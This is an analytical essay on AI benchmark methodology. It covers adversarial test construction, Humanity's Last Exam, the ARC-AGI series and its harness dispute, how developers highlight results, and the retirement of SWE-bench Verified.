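Bowman rejects that kind of inference in the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. Bowman recommends adversarial selection for collecting training data and studying how models behave, but calls it "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmarks. The argument starts from the purpose of a benchmark, which is to measure how well models do a particular task on a particular kind of language.

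A harder test is not necessarily more representative. A driving test held only on icy roads would be harder, but its results would be a poor guide to everyday driving. Adversarial selection keeps the questions that a chosen model gets wrong, so that model's mistakes determine what the test covers, and nobody has checked that those questions represent the task.

Bowman and Dahl pointed out that the test also stops covering skills the adversary has mastered. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, no questions that depend only on negation are kept, so the test may miss a later model's errors with negation.

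Comparisons between models also become unreliable. The adversary scores zero by design, and models that resemble it also score low. Bowman calls this a ranking artifact, a predictable pattern in a ranking that comes from how the makers built the test rather than from ability. Nie and colleagues' results include a clear example. Both models below had already trained on the errors from round 1.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
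|---|---|---|
| MNLI, an ordinary test | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Round 1, with BERT as the adversary | 44.2% | 68.7% |
| Round 2, with RoBERTa as the adversary | 32.6% | 19.3% |

RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the ordinary test. It also led by 24 points on the questions that workers wrote to fool BERT, but it trailed by 13 points on those written to fool RoBERTa in round 2. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, higher than either model scored in round 2.

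A low score doesn't show inability either. If a system ever makes a mistake or a debatable judgement, someone can collect those cases into a test on which it scores zero. The same method could make competent speakers appear to have no ability in their own language. Bowman therefore concludes that the method's absolute scores are meaningless, and warns that they encourage critics to understate what AI can do.

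### A better model that ranks lower

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and model A fails 100 of them. The test makers keep only those 100. Model B also fails 100 of the original tasks, but A failed only 50 of those. Model C fails 60, all of which A also failed.

| Model | Failures on all 1,000 tasks | Score on all 1,000 | Failures on the 100 kept | Score on the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
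| B | 100 | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| C | 60 | 94% | 60 | 40% |

C is the best model but ranks below B. A and B are equally good, yet the test puts them 50 points apart. The score on the selected tasks is

score = 1 − (failures shared with A) / (A's failures)

B's other 50 failures are on tasks that the makers discarded, so they don't lower its score. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards developers for making models that are different without being better. A developer could, for example, avoid the adversary's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes. In the extreme case, a model that failed all 900 discarded tasks and passed the other 100 would get a perfect score on this leaderboard.

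In this example, the ranking was wrong because the makers discarded 900 tasks, and they could correct it by scoring the models on those tasks too and weighting the two parts by size. B scores 94.4% on the discarded tasks and C scores 100%. The weighted totals are 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90% for B and 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 100% = 94% for C, which is the right order.

"Meaningless" is therefore a little too strong. B's 50% is the share of A's failures that B avoids, which doesn't measure how good B is at the task in general. But a company that already uses A and has a backlog of tasks A could not do might want that number.

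### Filtering with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, measured these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered four language datasets with a program called AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary.

AFLite first uses the adversary to convert every example into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few examples qualify for removal. The researchers then gave each filtered test to all 18 models, which they had trained separately.

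Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%.

The models' ranking changed with the adversary. The strongest adversaries scrambled the rankings on MNLI and SNLI. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. A model usually fell several places on a test that researchers had filtered with that same model. None rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were among the weakest, which had little or no room to drop.

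Some of the changes in ranking may have been noise. With the strongest adversary, the models' MNLI scores all fell between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model up or down the ranking. Any test that is too hard for all the models has this problem. But noise would not consistently lower models' rankings on the tests they had helped to filter, so that result is the best evidence of unfairness.

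The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each example in MNLI and SNLI, and their agreement was lower on the examples the filter kept, especially with strong adversaries. These questions might have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model's accuracy does not show which.

Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about questions that people write against a live model, because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in such projects. Their conclusion was also milder than Bowman's. They thought adversarial tests could still work as benchmarks if they covered the task broadly and nobody judged their difficulty by the adversary's score. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of these effects may have changed, but the arithmetic of the three-model example holds for models of any size.

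### Ways to use failures fairly

Bowman and Dahl suggest supplementing an ordinary benchmark with periodic adversarial competitions. In a competition, testers attack each model separately, and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures. A tester who tried the 1,000 tasks in random order would need about ten attempts to find a failure in A or B and about 17 to find one in C, so C again ranks first. However, the results depend on the testers' skill, and someone has to repeat the work for every new model.

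Kiela and colleagues propose using several different models as adversaries at once. How well this works depends on how the makers combine the models' failures. If they keep all 150 tasks that A or B fails, A and B each score 33% and C scores 60%, so C correctly comes first. If they keep only the 50 tasks that both A and B fail, A and B score zero, and C could score anything from 0% to 80%, depending on which of A's failures it shares.

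Neither rule helps with a model built after the makers chose the questions. If all its failures lay outside the selected tasks, it would score 100% under either rule. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but think a mix of good current models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones. They also recommend testing models on every past round and on ordinary questions, which would catch many of the failures a single adversarial set misses.

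Bowman would use adversarial selection only to find what gives models trouble. Test makers would study the failures and then hire careful people to write and check a representative sample of questions. This takes longer, but the test can be fairly small if it is hard enough. Test makers could also choose questions that unqualified people get wrong, which raises the difficulty without singling out any model.

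### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, used adversarial selection on a large scale to build Humanity's Last Exam. They released it in early 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on the older exam MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the makers' paper in *Nature*, describes the filter. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and two more OpenAI models tried those without pictures. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

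About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed the filter. Human reviewers and the organisers narrowed these to 3,000 for the launch, according to Scale AI. After corrections, the public exam has 2,500. The rule for written answers is the stricter of the two in the example with A and B, because it keeps only questions that every adversary fails. The models used in the filter were bound to score close to zero.

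| Model | Score | Used to filter questions? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without pictures) | 8.5% | No |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |

The last three models came out after the exam. The best early score on the full exam was 8%, by o1, which was one of the models used to choose the questions. The exam's makers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the points that models got to randomness, since a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. They caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

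### Wrong answers in the key

Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to raise the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. If no model gives the same wrong answer as the key, all 50 bad questions remain, so the filter alone raises their share from 5% to 21%.

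Human reviewers could have removed questions with wrong answers, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's original paper. The 30% error estimate for biology and chemistry, more precisely about 29%, came from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

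The makers then ran their own checks and estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap with FutureHouse comes from how each group counted. The makers also argue that some answers rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot easily look up. That may be true, but then readers have to take those answers on trust.

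*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also announces HLE-Rolling, a version to be updated regularly with corrections and new questions. Researchers could switch to it once errors in the original exam start to hide further progress.

### What the 8% showed, and what the rise shows

An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes the exam as a probe of what current AI systems "cannot do", while the exam's makers call it "a clear measure of AI progress". The early scores only weakly support the first description. In about four out of five attempts, the contributor's question did not pass the filter, presumably in most cases because a model could answer it, though some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. The same models would have scored much higher on a test that included those questions.

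o1's score of 8% therefore did not mean that it had 8% of experts' knowledge. There is also no obvious human score to compare it with, since each expert wrote questions in one field and few classicists could pass the chemistry section.

DeepSeek-R1's 8.5% is more informative, because nobody had used that model to choose questions. If the questions had been hard only for the filter models, an outside model of similar ability should have scored much higher. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't score much higher either, though it may share weaknesses with its predecessor in the filter. These results show that experts could write many short-answer questions that were hard for leading models in general.

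The exam's findings about overconfidence need the same care, because choosing questions that models fail can itself create a gap between confidence and accuracy. Models reported how sure they were of each answer, and the gaps were large, for example 83 points for o1. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but a test containing only the 100 questions it failed would show a 90-point gap. The gaps of 73 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 50 for GPT-5 are better evidence of overconfidence because those models weren't used to select the questions, although models that tend to fail the same questions as the ones used are still at a disadvantage.

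GPT-5's 25.3% was about three times the best early score. New models could in theory score higher by making different mistakes from the old ones, but the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet suggest that this effect was small in practice. Most of the rise therefore probably reflects an ability to answer questions that earlier models could not. In 2025, Phan and colleagues expected fast progress and thought scores above 50% were plausible by the end of the year.

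The size of the rise is harder to interpret. Choosing questions that models failed pushed the starting score close to zero, so the same improvement would have raised scores by fewer points on an unfiltered exam. The questions have also been public since early 2025, so some could have entered the training data of later models. The makers keep a private set of questions to detect this, and comparing scores on the two sets would show how much of the gain carries over to questions no developer has seen.

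Errors in the answer key also limit how long the exam can measure progress. Suppose a later model scores 75%. If experts dispute 15.4% of the answers and the model is marked wrong on every disputed question, those questions would account for about 60% of its failures. The true share would probably be lower, since a model can give the disputed answer. But as models improve, the questions they still fail will increasingly be ones with wrong answers in the key, much as would happen if someone ran the filter again.

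## ARC-AGI, a series built to expose a gap and then used to track progress

The ARC-AGI puzzles require almost no knowledge, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, which requires knowledge that few people have. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first set in 2019 to show that AI systems of the time did badly at something most people do easily. Scores on every version have since risen, and companies quote them when they release a model, so tests built to expose a limitation are now also used to measure progress.

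### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. This measure of efficiency takes into account the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much it practised) and how far the new tasks differ from what it practised.

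If two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A developer can produce high skill at almost any single task with enough data or enough built-in rules. Chollet therefore wants testers to control for priors and experience, and to compare general AI with people who start from similar basic knowledge.

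*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a reply written as a dialogue. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This objection matters more for interpreting scores, because someone can accept Chollet's definition and still doubt that coloured grids measure intelligence in that sense.

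### A grid puzzle

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented, fairly easy example with eight-row grids.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red bar of 2 cells in row 1, blue bar of 3 in row 3, green bar of 5 in row 6 | Green bar of 5 in row 8 |
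| Example 2 | Red bar of 4 cells in row 2, blue bar of 3 in row 4, green bar of 2 in row 5 | Red bar of 4 in row 8 |
| Test | Blue bar of 6 cells in row 3, red bar of 2 in row 5, green bar of 4 in row 7 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the green bar, the lowest bar or the longest bar, and move it to the bottom row. The second example rules out green and lowest, which leaves longest. The answer is therefore a blue bar of six cells in row 8. A program that only imitated the earlier answers would be unlikely to choose blue, since neither contains any.

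ARC-AGI tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. To check that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were easy for people, the makers tried them on more than 400 people with no special training. Tests built only by looking for questions that models fail lack this check. If ordinary people can solve a puzzle and a model cannot, the failure shows a real difference between them. Choosing tasks that are hard for AI still lowers initial scores, as filtering did for Humanity's Last Exam.

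### From 3% to 95.8%

The first version lasted about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reviews the earlier versions, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without a reasoning stage did badly regardless of size. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then showed that general-purpose models could also make progress.

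ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, which raised the average time people needed from about 30 seconds to about 300. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry that year reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

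Some of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers by computer, and train it on the worked solutions, repeating the process millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers.

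The passage shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge affected its score. By Chollet's definition, a model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles has shown less intelligence than one that gets the same score without practice, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much each model has practised.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

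In an invented game of this kind, pressing a key moves a small square one step. A grey line blocks the square's path, and a yellow block fills the only gap in the line. After some wandering, the player finds that the square turns yellow when it crosses a certain patch, and that a yellow square can push through the block. The level ends when the square reaches the far side. The next level has two blocks of different colours, so the player has to visit the patches in the right order.

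The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Ten members of the public try each game. For every level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and uses the one in the middle as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. If that person took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

level score = (h / a)²

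An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline player therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, so one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15.

| Level | Baseline actions | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
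|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | Did not finish | 0% | 5/15 |

This AI finishes four of five levels and scores about 25% for the game. The final score is the average over all the games.

At launch, ARC Prize announced that people could solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, with no limit on wasted moves, whereas the AI figure is the efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average human tester would have had an efficiency score of 48% on the public games. By that estimate, the gap in March was still very large, but closer to 48 points than to 100.

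Counting actions also leaves out how long a model thinks between moves and how much experience it gained in training, which is far more than any human tester has had. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model learns a new game in few moves, but weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, which takes all earlier experience into account.

### Six months from under 1% to 99.9%

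| Model | When reported | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

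Chollet had expected a leading model to saturate the test in about a year, according to a remark a commenter copied into a Hacker News thread with intenex, but one did so in half that time. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

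### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize first planned to test every model with one short prompt, no tools and no special software, because it had seen how much tailored software could raise a score. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness had evidently helped with some kinds of game without making the model better at unfamiliar games in general.

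In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) raised a different complaint. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about the last 42 screens, while a single level can take a person 50 moves.

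OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised the conversation when it grew too long instead of cutting off the beginning (OpenAI calls this compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products.

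The finding weakened the strong conclusions some people had drawn from the official score. Earlier that month, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had called Sol's 7.8% "scandalous". But OpenAI's new figure also led to a bad comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the hidden games used for the official leaderboard.

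Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He called the differences between companies' settings "a potential parity issue", but considered them acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

ARC Prize now publishes two results, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter lets the company's own software preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two "answer different evaluation questions".

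The standard harness has the advantage of treating all models alike, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from one company's better memory software. It also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize originally argued that a truly general system should need no outside help, just as a person can walk into the testing centre and start playing.

That comparison also supports the other side. A person at the testing centre remembers what they were thinking one move ago, while a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to play more like someone with severe memory loss and a notebook. The same interface is also harder for some models than others, since OpenAI trains its models to rely on the reasoning that the standard harness discards.

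Neither setup measures a model alone, because some software always has to decide what text the model sees. The adapter result is better evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games, since the adapter supplies memory but no strategy. It is also closer to what a customer gets. The standard result is more useful for comparing companies, though it partly measures note-taking. In the December figures, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but that does not show which would do better if each used its own company's software.

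Memory seems to matter more than long reasoning before each move. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort. Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for its best standard run.

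Constantin's headline goes too far, however, because most of the improvement came from the model, even though the harness made a large difference. The most widely shared figures were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, a gap of 92 points, but the two models used different harnesses. OpenAI noted on its scorecard that Sol would have scored roughly 30% with the harness used for Astra. Astra therefore gained about 70 points over Sol with similar software, and it gained 55 on the standard harness.

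### Three readings of the September result

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, and OpenAI's concerns economically valuable work. As EconoTimes (October 2026) notes, the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets that standard, and OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

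ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize had already warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

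The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), according to the main points reproduced in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. He considered the robustness of that ability the key question and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not, and called his whole assessment very tentative.

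ARC Prize and Marcus therefore agree on the main point, that Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn small, self-contained games quickly but does not resolve their doubts about messier tasks. A puzzle score cannot support OpenAI's slogan without a good deal of other evidence, some of which may exist.

### The December competition

ARC Prize also runs contests in which teams build systems specially for the test and run them on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*).

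*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest entries, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the contests' public leaderboards. The entry uses an open Chinese model that the team compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another copy revises their answers. For the games, the model tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts.

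ARC Prize wants to keep systems like this off its main leaderboard because people designed them with the test in mind. The score is little evidence of general intelligence, but it does show that a small team, using hardware it could afford, can now reach a level far above that of the best commercial models in early 2025.

### Moving the goalposts, or following a rule

ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Some observers see this pattern as moving the goalposts, with sceptics saying that AI lacks some essential ability and then producing another test when AI passes the first. The makers reply that every version has followed the same rule of looking for whatever gap remains between AI and people.

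The dates mostly support the makers. They released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. Two months earlier, o3 had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so they were not replacing a test that AI had just beaten. *ARC-AGI-3* called the gap "definitionally a moving target" months before Astra's result. The testing policy also gives a practical reason for releasing a new version about once a year, which is that hidden tasks slowly leak.

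A rule stated in advance can still mislead people. If the makers always search for what AI does badly, every version will open with a very low score, however fast AI is improving. The scores of 3% in May 2025 and 0.5% in March 2026 do not mean that AI made no progress in between. Progress shows up in how quickly scores rise on each version and how hard the makers have to look for the next gap.

The complaint about moving goalposts is fair when someone draws a large conclusion from a gap and keeps it after the gap has closed. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models could handle only domains they knew well, and called their limited ability in new domains a key reason why they fell short of AGI. Six months later a model, Astra, learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. ARC Prize acknowledged this, writing "Astra clears this bar". Anyone else who relied on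 the March argument should acknowledge the result too before citing the next test.

The rule that ordinary people can solve the tasks could be harder to keep in ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, and ARC Prize has said it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Untrained testers solved the earlier tasks in minutes. If they can also solve the new ones, the series will still measure the gap between AI and ordinary people. If the new tasks need a rare talent, most people will fail them too, and a low score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability most people have.

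## How developers present evaluation results

A developer can run hundreds of public tests on a new model. The developer then decides which results to put in the announcement, what to call the ability each test measures, and which cautions to leave for a longer document. Customers and journalists often see only the announcement.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the press releases and company blog posts for 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. The announcements highlighted 231 different benchmarks in total, but those for 27 of the releases highlighted none.

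Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most frequent, AIME 2025, is that year's edition of an American school mathematics contest, and it appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. The fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16%. Someone who compares two new models by their announcements may therefore find few tests in common.

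The 63.2% figure is a share of benchmarks, not of published scores, so it makes developers' results look less comparable than they are. Suppose ten developers each report the same five tests plus three that nobody else uses. Only one developer uses 30 of the 35 benchmarks (86%), yet five of the eight scores in every announcement are comparable. Real announcements overlap less than this, since no test appeared in even half of them.

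Developers also gave the same benchmark different labels. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A ten-point rise on LiveCodeBench is evidence of better coding. Programming takes reasoning, so calling the rise a gain in reasoning isn't false, but it encourages readers to expect better legal or medical reasoning, which the programming problems did not test.

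A growing number of the tests came from developers. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had helped create and then used on its own models, and more than half dated from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A developer that writes a test can keep the questions out of training data, but it may also choose tasks that suit its models, even without meaning to.

None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety. For example, no announcement included a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Developers did report results on at least one kind of weakness, since SimpleQA, the eighth most popular benchmark, tests whether models get facts right.

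The study's main limitation is that it excludes model cards (also called system cards), the longer technical documents where developers usually report safety tests. The study shows that safety results were missing from the most public document, but developers may still have done safety testing. It also covers only one year, and one researcher sorted the benchmarks into categories, though the other two reviewed the choices.

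Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. The shifting labels are good evidence for this. But readers can't tell from announcements which results a company left out, so the data cannot show whether developers tend to hide bad scores.

### How GPQA became a capability score

GPQA Diamond was the second most popular benchmark in the study, and the most popular among Western developers. Its makers wrote the questions for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

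In a simple experiment on supervising AI, a lawyer answers a chemistry question with help from an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong. Chemists already agree on the answer, so the researchers can check whether the advice helped or misled the lawyer. If the lawyer could find the answer with a quick web search, the researchers would learn little about supervision. GPQA therefore required questions that were "hard and Google-proof".

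Those requirements also suit an exam for models, because the questions are hard and have known answers. This new use is reasonable as long as developers' claims stay close to what the questions cover, which is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. The score is weaker evidence about general knowledge or about reasoning in other fields. Baack and colleagues add that a question can be hard to look up because little has been written about it, rather than because it takes much reasoning.

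They also argue that a high GPQA score suggests a potentially dangerous model, one whose abilities have outpaced human oversight. The score alone doesn't support that, because it measures how often the model is right, whereas an oversight experiment measures whether a non-expert can tell when the model is wrong. High scores do make the original oversight experiment harder to run. If the model is right 95% of the time, a non-expert who believes everything it says will also score 95%. To learn much about oversight, researchers would have to make the model argue for wrong answers.

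### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, published on 13 August 2024, presents the benchmark of 500 software problems as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, rather than as a launch score. OpenAI treated a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

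The original SWE-bench gave models real bug reports from public software projects and checked each fix with tests from the same projects. Some of those tests required details the model could not know. In one task, the fix had to produce a warning worded exactly as the project's developers had agreed in a discussion the model could not see. Flaws like this made models look less capable, and therefore less risky, than they were.

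OpenAI paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, rejected 68.3% of them and picked 500 of the rest for a new test. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the old test and 33.2% on the new one. The new test had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By 2025, SWE-bench Verified was the fourth most common benchmark in announcements of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. OpenAI stopped reporting it on 23 February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty scoring and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

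OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Usually, a test rejected working fixes, for example because it required a function name that wasn't in the instructions. OpenAI had picked these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those were all impossible and all the others were sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

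GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, including models from Anthropic and Google, about every task, over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some solutions or task descriptions.

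This is strong evidence that a small gain near 80% is a poor measure of coding ability. It does not invalidate the earlier rise from 33%, and OpenAI limited its conclusion to "today's performance levels".

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring the test, since contamination can inflate the scores of rival models, especially open ones. OpenAI gained from casting doubt on a crowded leaderboard, but it also published evidence against its own model, and its next audit undermined its advice.

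In February, OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken and retracted its recommendation.

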